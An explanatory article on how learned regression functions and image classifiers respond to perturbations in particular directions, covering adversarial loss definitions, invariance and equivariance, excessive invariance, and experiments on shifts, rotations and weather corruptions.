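# Robustness of learned regression functions to input perturbations in particular directions: shifts, rotations and weather

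## What does it mean to perturb a regression function's input in one direction?

Regression means learning from examples how the expected value of an outcome depends on an input. The input may be a few numbers, such as the floor area and age of a house, or a few million, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Once the learned function is in use, its inputs usually differ slightly in form from the training examples. Its users need to know which changes make the predictions inaccurate, and the direction of a change can matter as much as its size.

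The standard examples are images that shift or rotate a little and road scenes that change with the weather. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, give these as the reason for studying functions whose smoothness depends on direction. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) similarly says that a classifier's output may have to stay the same despite changes in snow, lighting, season, clutter and a pedestrian's position in the frame.

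### The regression model

The usual model is

Y = f(X) + ξ

Here X is the input, a list of d numbers, and Y is the outcome. The regression function f(x) is the average outcome among all cases whose input equals x, written E[Y | X = x]. The noise ξ averages zero at every input. If X records a house's floor area and age and Y is its price, f(x) is the mean price of houses of that area and age, and ξ is a particular house's price minus that mean.

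Of all guesses of Y, f has the smallest average squared error, as Chen and Shah (2018) prove in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*. The error of any guess g(x) is (Y − f(x)) + (f(x) − g(x)). When this is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because the noise, Y − f(x), averages to zero. This leaves the variance of the noise plus the squared distance between g(x) and f(x). Choosing g = f removes the distance but not the noise variance.

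In practice f is unknown, so people use a sample of n pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) to compute an estimator f̂, a function meant to approximate f. One simple estimator averages the outcomes of the k training inputs nearest to x. Methods of this kind are nonparametric, meaning they do not assume a formula for f, such as a straight line. They rely on f being smooth enough that nearby inputs have similar expected outcomes.

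Classification fits the same model. Suppose Y is 1 when a photograph shows a stop sign and 0 when it does not. The average of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability that it equals 1, so f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, call this probability the regression function. Their plug-in classifier estimates it and outputs the label 1 when the estimate is at least one half. With more than two labels, there is one regression function per label, and the classifier picks the label with the largest estimate, as in *Nonparametric Unsupervised Classification* (2012). An image classifier that outputs a probability for each label therefore estimates several regression functions.

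Results about the error of f̂ and results about the accuracy of a classifier do not convert into each other at a fixed rate. A good estimate of the probability guarantees a good classifier. Audibert and Tsybakov cite a bound under which the excess misclassification rate is at most twice the average absolute error of the estimated probability. But a classifier can also be good when the estimate is much worse. Chen and Shah give the example of a regression function that fluctuates wildly near some point yet always stays above one half, so the value is hard to estimate but the label is easy. Similarly, a perturbation that lowers an estimated probability from 0.95 to 0.60 changes the regression estimate a lot without changing the label, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label.

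### The perturbation set and the loss

The perturbations considered here occur after training. A statistician fits f̂ to clean data, then something changes a new input x to x + δ, and f̂ returns its value at x + δ. The literature calls the source of this change an adversary or attacker, whether it is a person looking for the most damaging change or a natural cause such as snow. The adversary has no access to the training data. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025) study a different problem in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, where an adversary corrupts part of the training data.

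The perturbation set Δ contains every change δ that the adversary may make to the input. It includes δ = 0, so the adversary can leave the input unchanged, and the changed input must stay in the domain of f. In the simplest setting, Δ is the same for all inputs. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) allows each input x its own set A(x) of possible replacements. Images need this generality because moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes its pixel values by an amount that depends on the photograph, so no single vector δ represents this shift for all photographs.

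Peng and Yang's first paper measures the damage with the adversarial sup-norm loss:

L(f, f̂) = sup over x, sup over δ in Δ, of |f(x) − f̂(x + δ)|

The supremum ("sup") is the largest value or, if there is no largest value, the smallest number that no value exceeds. The loss is therefore the largest gap between the true value and the estimate over all inputs and permitted changes. When Δ contains only zero, this is the ordinary sup-norm loss, the largest error of f̂ on clean inputs. The loss is random because the estimator depends on a random sample, and the adversarial risk is the average loss over samples.

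The formula compares f(x), the truth at the original input, with f̂(x + δ), the estimate at the perturbed input. This works well when the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, as when snow covers a stop sign, but less well when the correct answer changes too. Suppose the perturbation adds ten square metres to a house's recorded floor area. If a clerk mistyped the area, the price to predict is still that of the original house, and the loss makes the right comparison. If the owner built an extension, the house is now worth more, and the loss counts it as an error when the estimator correctly predicts a higher price.

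Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions used for classifiers by what they compare with the prediction at the changed input. This can be the prediction at the original input ("prediction change"), the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance"), or the true label of the changed input ("error region"). The adversarial sup-norm loss is the regression counterpart of the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the changed input is misclassified. The three definitions agree when no permitted change alters the true label and the classifier is right on the original inputs. When permitted changes do alter the true value, even an estimator equal to the true regression function f has a positive loss under the corrupted-instance definition, because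 f(x) and f(x + δ) differ. No estimator can avoid all of this loss, and the smallest achievable value is the ideal adversarial loss.

Taking the worst case over x is stricter than averaging over inputs, but an average on clean data can hide errors that matter under perturbation. Peng and Yang's second paper gives an example. Suppose the true function is zero on the interval from 0 to 1, and an estimator is wrong only at a grid of exp(n) evenly spaced points. A random input lands on one of those points with probability zero, so the average clean error can be excellent. But an adversary who can move inputs by as little as exp(−n) can push practically any input onto a bad point, which makes the average error under perturbation as large as the error at those points. Robustness requires accuracy throughout the neighbourhood of an input, which the average clean error does not measure.

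### A ball and a single direction

Most work on adversarial inputs takes Δ to be a ball, the set of all δ whose length is at most some radius q. A Euclidean ball treats all directions alike. Other norms give it corners, but every coordinate still gets the same allowance. The alternative is to confine the perturbation to one coordinate:

Δ = {δ : |δ₁| ≤ q, δ₂ = … = δ_d = 0}

This set is a line segment through the center of the ball. It permits fewer changes than the ball, so the loss under it cannot exceed the loss under the ball. The difference depends on how f and f̂ vary along that coordinate.

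A radius alone describes a perturbation badly, as photographs show. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) alters a picture of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same largest change to any pixel value, 240 on a scale of 255. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change of colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of something else. A ball around the original picture wide enough to include the blurred version also includes the fourth, so a classifier that gave the same answer over the whole ball would be wrong for some of the pictures in it.

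A function of two variables makes the same point with numbers anyone can check. Peng and Yang use this one in their simulations, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5

The function f is steep in x₁, especially near x₁ = 0, and nearly flat in x₂. The table shows how much f changes when one input increases by 0.1 and the other is held fixed.

| Starting value of x₁ | Change in f when x₁ grows by 0.1 | Change in f when x₂ grows by 0.1 |
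|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

At the left edge, the same step changes f about thirty times as much along x₁ as along x₂, and at the right edge five times as much. The ratio also depends on the length of the step, because the square root has no finite slope at zero. From x₁ = 0, a step of 0.01 changes f by 0.1 along x₁ and by 0.001 along x₂, a factor of a hundred.

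The adversarial sup-norm loss of an estimator that equals f depends on which inputs the adversary may move. If it may move only x₁, by up to 0.1 in either direction, the loss is 0.316. If it may move only x₂, by the same amount, the loss is 0.01. If it may move both by up to 0.1, so that Δ is a square, the loss is 0.326, and nearly all of it comes from x₁. Someone who saw only the loss for the square could not tell that moving x₂ is almost harmless.

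In the simulations, the perturbation sets are rectangles. At the strongest setting, the adversary may move one input by up to 0.4 and the other by up to 0.025. For an estimator equal to f, the loss is 0.635 when x₁ has the larger limit and 0.198 when x₂ does, so changing only the rectangle's orientation reduces the loss by more than two thirds.

A fitted estimator f̂ need not have the same shape as the true function f, so flatness of f in some direction keeps the loss small under perturbations in that direction only if f̂ is also accurate. Suppose f̂ equals f plus a ripple of height 0.05 along x₂, with waves much shorter than 0.1. On clean inputs, the error of f̂ never exceeds 0.05. When x₂ may move by up to 0.1, the loss rises to about 0.06. The variation of f alone would cause a loss of about 0.01, and the rest comes from the error in f̂.

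Direction matters in this example because the function depends differently on each input. If we know only that f is equally smooth in every direction, the worst function consistent with that knowledge may be steep along any axis, so an adversary gains nothing by preferring one. Peng and Yang note that in their results the best achievable rate of error is the same for every attack direction unless the assumed smoothness differs between directions.

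### Invariance, equivariance and robustness

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays exactly the same. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (Marcos, Volpi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of asking whether an aerial photograph contains any cars. Rotating the photograph should not change the answer. In symbols, f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is the rotation.

Equivariance means that when the input changes, the output changes in a known, matching way. For example, if a function marks the cars in a photograph, rotating the photograph should rotate the marks with it. In general, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing, as *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) notes. Marcos and colleagues use "equivariance" only when the input and output undergo the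 same transformation, and call the general case covariance. Both equivariance and invariance are exact properties, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that trained networks often lack them in practice and are vulnerable to translations and rotations of images.

Robustness is a matter of degree, and it requires the error to stay small under the worst change in the perturbation set. The two-variable function above is not invariant to x₂, since its value changes with x₂, but an estimator equal to it is still robust to steps of 0.1 in that direction, with a loss of 0.01. An estimator can also be invariant without being robust. The constant estimator f̂ = 0.05 is unaffected by any perturbation, but its error can reach 0.55 because the true function ranges from −0.5 to 0.6.

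## When should a prediction ignore a change in the input?

A useful estimator has to ignore some changes in its input and respond to others, and the training data often do not determine which to ignore.

### Reasons for demanding invariance

A prediction should ignore a change in the input when the change leaves the correct answer the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) states this condition using an oracle, an idealised judge who knows the correct label of any input. In practice the oracle is usually a person. A change is a nuisance if the oracle gives the same label before and after it, and semantic if the label differs. Moving a dog to the left of a photograph is a nuisance change, and replacing it with a cat is a semantic one. For a regression function f, the condition is f(x + δ) = f(x). Where it holds, requiring invariance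 need not reduce accuracy, by a theorem covered later with the function classes.

Whether it is worth requiring a prediction to ignore a change in the input depends on where people will use the model. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, points out that people usually test a classifier on images from the same source as its training images, then deploy it where images are noisier. In one of his examples, a classifier can label a fish photographed on grass as a rabbit because its training images showed grass behind rabbits but not behind fish.

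A harmless and common change needs special treatment only when the training data contain too few examples of it for the estimator to learn from. The digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten numerals, are all centred and straightened. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) remark in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that even an infinite supply of digits prepared this way might lack some images that people can easily read.

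The usual remedy is data augmentation, or adding altered copies of the training images under their original labels. Modas notes that training on random rotations of up to 10° may not protect a classifier against larger ones. But a wider range also trains the classifier to give the same answer for larger rotations, so whoever sets the range is assuming that the correct answer stays the same throughout it.

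### A wrong measurement or a real change

When f(x + δ) differs from f(x), which of the two a prediction should be compared with depends on why the input changed, as with the house's floor area. If something corrupted the measurement, the true value is still f(x), and the adversarial sup-norm loss is the right loss.

If the change happened in the world, the correct value is now f(x + δ), and the error is |f(x + δ) − f̂(x + δ)|. The largest such error over all inputs and permitted changes equals the largest value of |f(z) − f̂(z)| over all inputs z. This is because every changed input lies in the domain, and every point of the domain is reachable with δ = 0, which is permitted. The worst-case error is therefore the ordinary sup-norm loss, which does not depend on the perturbation set.

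The adversarial and ordinary losses can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose the true function is again √x₁ + 0.1·x₂ − 0.5, the estimator equals it, and x₁ can move by up to 0.1. The adversarial loss is then 0.316 and the ordinary loss is 0. If the change in x₁ is real, the true value changes too, so the adversarial loss penalizes correct predictions. But if the change is a measurement error, predictions can be wrong by up to 0.316, and the ordinary loss doesn't include this error.

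Diochnos and colleagues work out a case in which the penalty grows with the adversary's allowance. The true rule outputs 1 only when every one of several yes-or-no conditions holds, as in a checklist. Suppose there are ten conditions, each met or unmet with equal probability, and the learned rule is identical to the true one. An adversary may flip up to r of the answers. If we compare the output with the truth at the original input, their formula gives the share of inputs on which this perfect rule fails:

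2⁻¹⁰ × (1 + the number of ways to pick between 1 and r of the ten conditions)

This share is 176/1024, or 17%, for r = 3 and 62% for r = 5. If we instead compare the output with the truth at the changed input, the share is zero for every r. Each comparison is sensible for some checklists. If a mechanic ticked three boxes by mistake, the rule passes an unfit machine, but if the mechanic repaired the three faults, the rule is right to pass it.

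Researchers often compare predictions with the truth at the original input, even when the truth at the perturbed input would suit the problem better. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that perturbed inputs usually have no labels, so the error there can't be measured. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) takes more care, counting a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier gives the same label before and after it, and treating other disagreements as ordinary errors. For regression, *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives each example a joint region of possible inputs and outcomes, and requires the model's prediction band to cover the whole region. This framework can represent both the clerk's typing error and the extension to the house, if someone knows roughly how the extra area affects the price.

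Snow on a road sign fits neither description perfectly. The sign underneath is unchanged, which suggests that the truth is f(x). But f is the expected outcome given the picture, and a picture half covered in snow contains less information. Suppose nine in ten pictures this obscured show a stop sign. The best estimate from the picture alone is then 0.9, even if the clean picture would have justified 1. The adversarial loss assigns this estimate an error of 0.1, which comes from the snow and not from the model. The loss is therefore a poor measure of how well the model used the information in the picture, though it describes the danger on the road reasonably well.

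### Where invariance fails

A 6 rotated by 10° is still a 6, but rotating it by 180° makes it a 9. All the rotated versions of an image form its orbit, and the subset produced by small rotations is a transformation set. A digit classifier should therefore be invariant over the transformation set but not over the whole orbit.

Requiring too much invariance causes an error that is easy to bound. Let f be the probability that an image shows a 6, so that f is 1 for a clear 6 and 0 for the same image upside down. An estimator that is invariant to half-turns gives both images the same value, so it is wrong by at least ½ on one of them. In general, an estimator that is invariant to a change g has an error of at least half of |f(x) − f(g(x))| on at least one of the inputs x and g(x). This bound does not depend on sample size, so more data will not help. There is also no obvious angle at which to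 stop requiring invariance. People begin to hesitate somewhere between 10° and 180°, and any cut-off is a judgement about digits that cannot be derived from a theorem about rotations.

The cause of the rotation also matters here. If a page went through the scanner upside down, the writer still meant 6, and the rotation is a measurement error. But the image is the same as that of an upright 9. An estimator that sees only this image cannot label both cases correctly, so its adversarial loss is at least ½. To tell them apart, it would need other evidence, such as the printed text on the page.

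The same problem arises when a model's output is a number, such as the steering angle of a car. Suppose the camera image shows a straight road and the correct angle is 0°. Then the lane shifts slightly to the left in the image. If the car has drifted to the right, it must steer left, say by 3°. But if the camera has slipped in its bracket, the car is still in the middle of the lane and the correct angle is still 0°. The table gives the errors of two models, one that responds to the shift and one that ignores it.

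| Why the lane moved in the picture | Correct angle | Error of a model that steers 3° left | Error of a model that keeps to 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drifted | 3° left | 0° | 3° |
| The camera slipped | 0° | 3° | 0° |

The adversarial loss uses the correct angle for the original picture in both rows, so it is lower for the model that ignores the shift, even when ignoring it lets the car leave its lane. For a car that drifts, the sensible requirement is equivariance, meaning that the angle changes by a known amount as the road shifts. Rain alters many more pixels than a small shift does, but it doesn't change the road's course, so the angle should stay the same. Tests of steering models in artificial rain rely on this assumption. The number of altered pixels is therefore a bad guide to whether the output should change.

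### Models that ignore too much

In these examples a person asks for too much invariance, but a network can also learn it in training when nobody asks for it. To find out what a classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that they could run backwards. Its output contains as many numbers as its input, so no information is lost. A few of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the others when it chooses a class. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the scores of the first.

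They could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores in this way, both on MNIST and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, which is within the range of the standard networks they compared it with. A conventional network cannot run backwards, but a search on one produced approximately the same failure.

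Their explanation is that once one feature predicts the label, using further features hardly lowers the training loss. They tested this by adding such a feature to MNIST. In one version, each training image had an extra pixel whose position indicated the digit. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. The test images had no extra pixel in the first version and random textures in the second. A standard network made no errors on the training images but, having learned to ignore the shape of the digit, got 73.8% of the test images wrong in the pixel version and 87.8% in the texture version.

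As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues added a training term that penalises information about the class in the discarded numbers. This reduced their own network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel version and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture version. The improvement is real, but the network still performs poorly, misreading about a third of the digits when one pixel is missing.

Training for robustness can make a classifier more likely to ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist every change within a fixed distance of an input were more vulnerable to changes of meaning than classifiers without such training. Tramèr and colleagues then explained why and measured the effect with human judges.

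Tramèr and colleagues' explanation is that, as in the rose hip pictures, a ball wide enough to include an image's harmless changes can also include a change of class. A model that gives the same answer over the whole ball is then wrong about any image whose class has changed, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. A smaller ball leaves out some of the harmless changes, and the model may fail on those. No radius avoids both errors. They also prove that constructing a distance that always ranks harmless changes below changes of class is as hard as the classification task itself, because comparing a new image with labelled ones under that distance would classify it perfectly.

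One experiment altered MNIST images to resemble different digits. An automatic method found the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, then moved each pixel towards it by no more than a fixed amount. Another 50 images were altered by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand.

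For 87% of the test images, a proof showed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter one classifier's correct answer. On the 100 automatic images, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but agreed with the human judges only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same even under some changes that alter the correct answer.

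A network without robustness training also did badly, agreeing with people on only 33% of the images that had changed digit at a limit of 0.3, but a network trained against changes of that size agreed on none. These percentages are based on few images, because the automatic method changed the judges' answer only about a fifth of the time at this limit. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because vulnerability rose with the radius across a series of trained models.

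### What later work answered

One natural response is to train on both kinds of example. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to robustness training made the models agree more with the human judges, but models trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended one. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network directly on images whose digit had changed. They needed people to label these images because the automatic method's labels were unreliable. The table shows accuracy on unaltered digits, on digits with a misleading but harmless perturbation, and on the handmade images from the earlier study.

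| Training | Unaltered digits | Harmless perturbation | Changed digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Harmless perturbations only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Harmless perturbations, then changed digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gives the best compromise but does not remove the conflict. The resulting network is less robust to harmless perturbations than the network trained only on them, and less accurate on changed digits than the network with standard training.

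In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give some evidence that this matters for photographs as well as for MNIST, which is a very simple dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best models classified barely more than 70% of images correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models and datasets of different sizes and predicted a ceiling near 90%. A small study with human judges put human performance near 90% too, because some attacks within the permitted ball produce images that no longer fit their labels. If that estimate is right, a model can score much above 90% only by giving some images labels that no longer fit them.

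Muthukumar and colleagues instead propose using training data to choose the permitted changes separately for each image and direction. They call a direction unsafe at an image if a long enough step along it changes the correct label. For example, the direction from a picture of a dog to a training picture of a cat is unsafe. For a change δ and an unsafe direction u, they measure how far δ goes along u and divide this by an estimate of how far one can go along u before the correct label changes. The threat of δ is the largest of these ratios, with steps away from the other class counting as zero. A change to an image is permitted if its threat is below a chosen threshold.

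The distance to the change of label is unknown, so the method uses half the distance to the training picture. If a training picture of a cat is 10 units away, half the distance is 5, and a step of 4 units straight towards the picture has a threat of 4/5 = 0.8. A step of 6 units has a threat of 1.2, so a threshold of 1 excludes it. A step at right angles to that direction adds no threat from this picture, however long the step is. The full method for ImageNet repeats the calculation with 50 training images from every other class.

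Muthukumar and colleagues compared the threat of 150 corruptions, including noise, blur and weather at five levels of severity, with the threat of turning one validation image into another of a different class. When they measured threat by the largest change to any pixel, every limit that excluded the class changes also excluded many harmless corruptions. They could exclude the class changes and keep most of the corruptions with the new measure. However, the halving is a rule of thumb, and the averages they report do not guarantee a correct permitted set for any particular image. The measure also assigns a high threat to some of the most severe weather corruptions, which, as they note, remove most of the signal. A designer who relied on it would therefore not require a classifier to ignore some of the heaviest snow and fog, even when the object behind it is the same.

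## How do small shifts and rotations affect image classifiers?

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that standard networks tolerate neither small shifts nor rotations well, even though standard training includes random cropping, which moves the object within the frame. Researchers had trained networks on distorted images long before anyone measured how much the worst distortion can reduce accuracy. Patrice Simard and colleagues did so with handwritten digits in 2003, and Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their 2012 ImageNet network on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs. Random cropping became standard after that.

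### Searching for the worst shift and rotation

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size. The largest shift was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are about 30 pixels wide, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. If we measure positions from the centre of the image, a rotation by θ followed by a shift of (a, b) moves the pixel at (u, v) to

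u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + a

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + b

The new positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so the software blends neighbouring pixels. It fills the empty corners with black.

Three numbers, θ, a and b, describe every permitted change to a photograph with more than 268,000 pixel values, so it is practical to try a large share of the possibilities. The grid search tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gave 775 versions of each image. Worst-of-10, which needs less computation, drew ten changes at random and kept the most harmful. Gradient search started from a random change and adjusted the three numbers over 200 steps, each time in the direction that most increased the network's loss.

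The table shows the share of test images that standard networks classified correctly. Where a search was used, an image counts as correct only if the network still gives the original label to the most harmful version the search found.

| Change to the test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
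| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

These figures average over images, whereas the adversarial sup-norm loss is measured at the worst image, and they count only changes of label. They still show that shifts and rotations can cause errors without an attacker choosing them. A single random shift and rotation lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and the network misclassified most images at least once in ten random tries.

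Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2% under the worst shift alone and 24.7% under the worst rotation alone, but the range of rotations was also larger. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 30° moves the middle of each edge by about 8 pixels, while the largest shift along either axis is 3 pixels. Combining the two is much worse than either alone. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.8% under the worst shift and 71.0% under the worst rotation, so at most 39% of digits were misclassified under one or the other. With the two combined, 74% were misclassified, so at least a third of the digits were classified correctly under every shift and every rotation on the grid but misclassified under some combination.

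Shifting or rotating an image moves part of it out of the frame, which could explain some of the failures. To check, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to each image, wide enough to keep all of its content in view, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Accuracy under grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet result was worse than without the border.

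### Why gradient search fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 200 steps of gradient search to choose a shift and rotation reduced classifiers' accuracy about as much as choosing a single one at random. This was unexpected because gradient search is the standard way to find harmful changes to individual pixels, and it does so reliably.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classification loss for several images against the shift and the angle, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that always moves uphill from a random start stops at a nearby peak, which is usually too low to change the predicted label. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient doesn't show which way to move. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having so few parameters makes the problem worse, because a search stuck on a low peak can adjust only three numbers, compared with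 thousands for a search that changes pixels.

The angles that caused errors also formed scattered patches, so a network could misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly at angles on either side. Testing a few angles therefore reveals little about the angles between them. For most images, only a small share of the 775 changes caused an error, but for a significant minority, at least a fifth did.

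Training a network to resist small changes to its pixels did not help much either. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 80.2% of unchanged images correctly but only 6.0% under grid search. On MNIST, the equivalent network scored 1.2% under grid search, compared with 26.0% for a network without this training. A small rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so it lies well outside the range of changes the network was trained to resist.

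### What training on shifted and rotated images changes

Engstrom and colleagues compared data augmentation, which shifts and rotates training images at random, with a stricter method called worst-of-10 training. This method generates ten random changes to each image and trains only on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as standard training. They also tested voting, where the trained network classifies several randomly moved copies of an image and returns the most common label.

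| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random changes | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst of 10 from a wider range, plus vote | 93.4% | 81.5% | 73.4% | 56.2% |

Training on random shifts and rotations helped a great deal on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by ten points. That ImageNet network did slightly better on randomly moved photographs (68.6%) than on unchanged ones, presumably because it had seen so few unchanged ones in training. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under grid search by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unchanged photographs. Even in the best ImageNet result, accuracy was 17 points lower under the worst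 shift and rotation than on unchanged photographs.

Standard training already included random crops. Without them, the ImageNet network's accuracy under grid search fell from 31.4% to 16.5%.

Some of the improvement depends on how the software fills the corners that rotation leaves empty. Engstrom and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on rotated images with black corners and another on rotated images whose corners mirrored the nearby content. Under grid search, the first network scored 59.9% on test images with black corners and 40.6% on those with mirrored corners. The second scored 41.5% with black corners and 54.0% with mirrored ones. Each network had therefore learned to tolerate a particular simulation of rotation. A tilted camera produces neither kind of corner because it records more of the scene, so these scores may overstate how well the networks would handle its images.

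### Penalising a change in the output

Training on moved images asks the network for the right label on each version. It does not directly ask for the same output on all versions. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added that second demand as a penalty. Write f̂(x) for the network's output, ℓ for the classification loss and G(x) for the permitted versions of image x. Training then minimises the average of

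ℓ(f̂(X), Y) + λ·R(X, Y)

where R measures how much the output changes over G(X) and the number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary worst-case training fits this formula. It uses λ = 1 and

R = max over x′ in G(X) of ℓ(f̂(x′), Y) − ℓ(f̂(X), Y)

The loss on the original image cancels, and what remains is the loss on the worst version. Yang and colleagues' main alternatives compare the two outputs with each other and leave out the label. One is the squared distance between them:

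R = max over x′ in G(X) of ‖f̂(X) − f̂(x′)‖²

The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If p_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to label k for image x, then

R = max over x′ in G(X) of Σ_k p_k(x′)·log(p_k(x′) / p_k(X))

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives a rotated version 0.6 and 0.4. The predicted label is correct both times, but the KL penalty for this pair is 0.6·log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. If the network had given 0.6 and 0.4 to both versions, the penalty would be zero, even though the probability of "cat" for the original photograph would be lower. The penalty measures only agreement between the versions, so training also needs the classification loss to make the predictions accurate. Yang and colleagues also tried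 variants that compute the classification loss on the moved image instead of the original, and others that replace the maximum with a single random change.

They tested the penalties on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The range of changes and the 775-point grid were the same as before. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, grid search | SVHN, unchanged | SVHN, grid search |
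|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random changes | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random changes, KL penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of 10, squared-distance penalty | 90.5% | 77.1% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Worst of 10, KL penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Adding the KL penalty to worst-of-10 training removed between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining errors on both datasets. The penalty helped even more when added to training with random changes, where it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under grid search by 15 points. With the penalty, training with random changes did slightly better there than worst-of-10 training without one, and it needs less computation.

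Yang and colleagues chose λ by its results on the test images, which makes the penalised methods look a little better than they are. But the methods' advantage held over a wide range of λ, so this choice can explain only a small part of it. The grid of 775 changes per image also misses some harmful ones. When the team tried 7,500, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by one to three points, and the penalised network lost the least.

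They found that gradient search is a poor attack but worked well for choosing training examples. Combined with a KL penalty, it gave their best CIFAR-10 result, 78.9% accuracy under grid search. However, testing with gradient search can make a network look more robust than it is. One network trained with gradient search scored 89.9% when gradient search also chose the test shifts and rotations, but 69.7% under grid search, so the first test missed two thirds of the errors.

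The more robust networks were a percentage point or two less accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, but more accurate on unperturbed SVHN images. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain on SVHN to the naturally tilted digits already in its test set, which a network that handles tilt well classifies more accurately.

### Networks with built-in symmetry

Another approach is to build equivariance into the network. A convolutional network already has it for shifts, at least approximately, because it applies the same small filters at every position. A group-equivariant network also applies each filter in several orientations. Rotating the image by 90° then only rearranges the internal values, so a final layer that averages over the orientations gives the same output. Other designs estimate the rotation and undo it, or change the image's coordinates so that a rotation becomes a shift.

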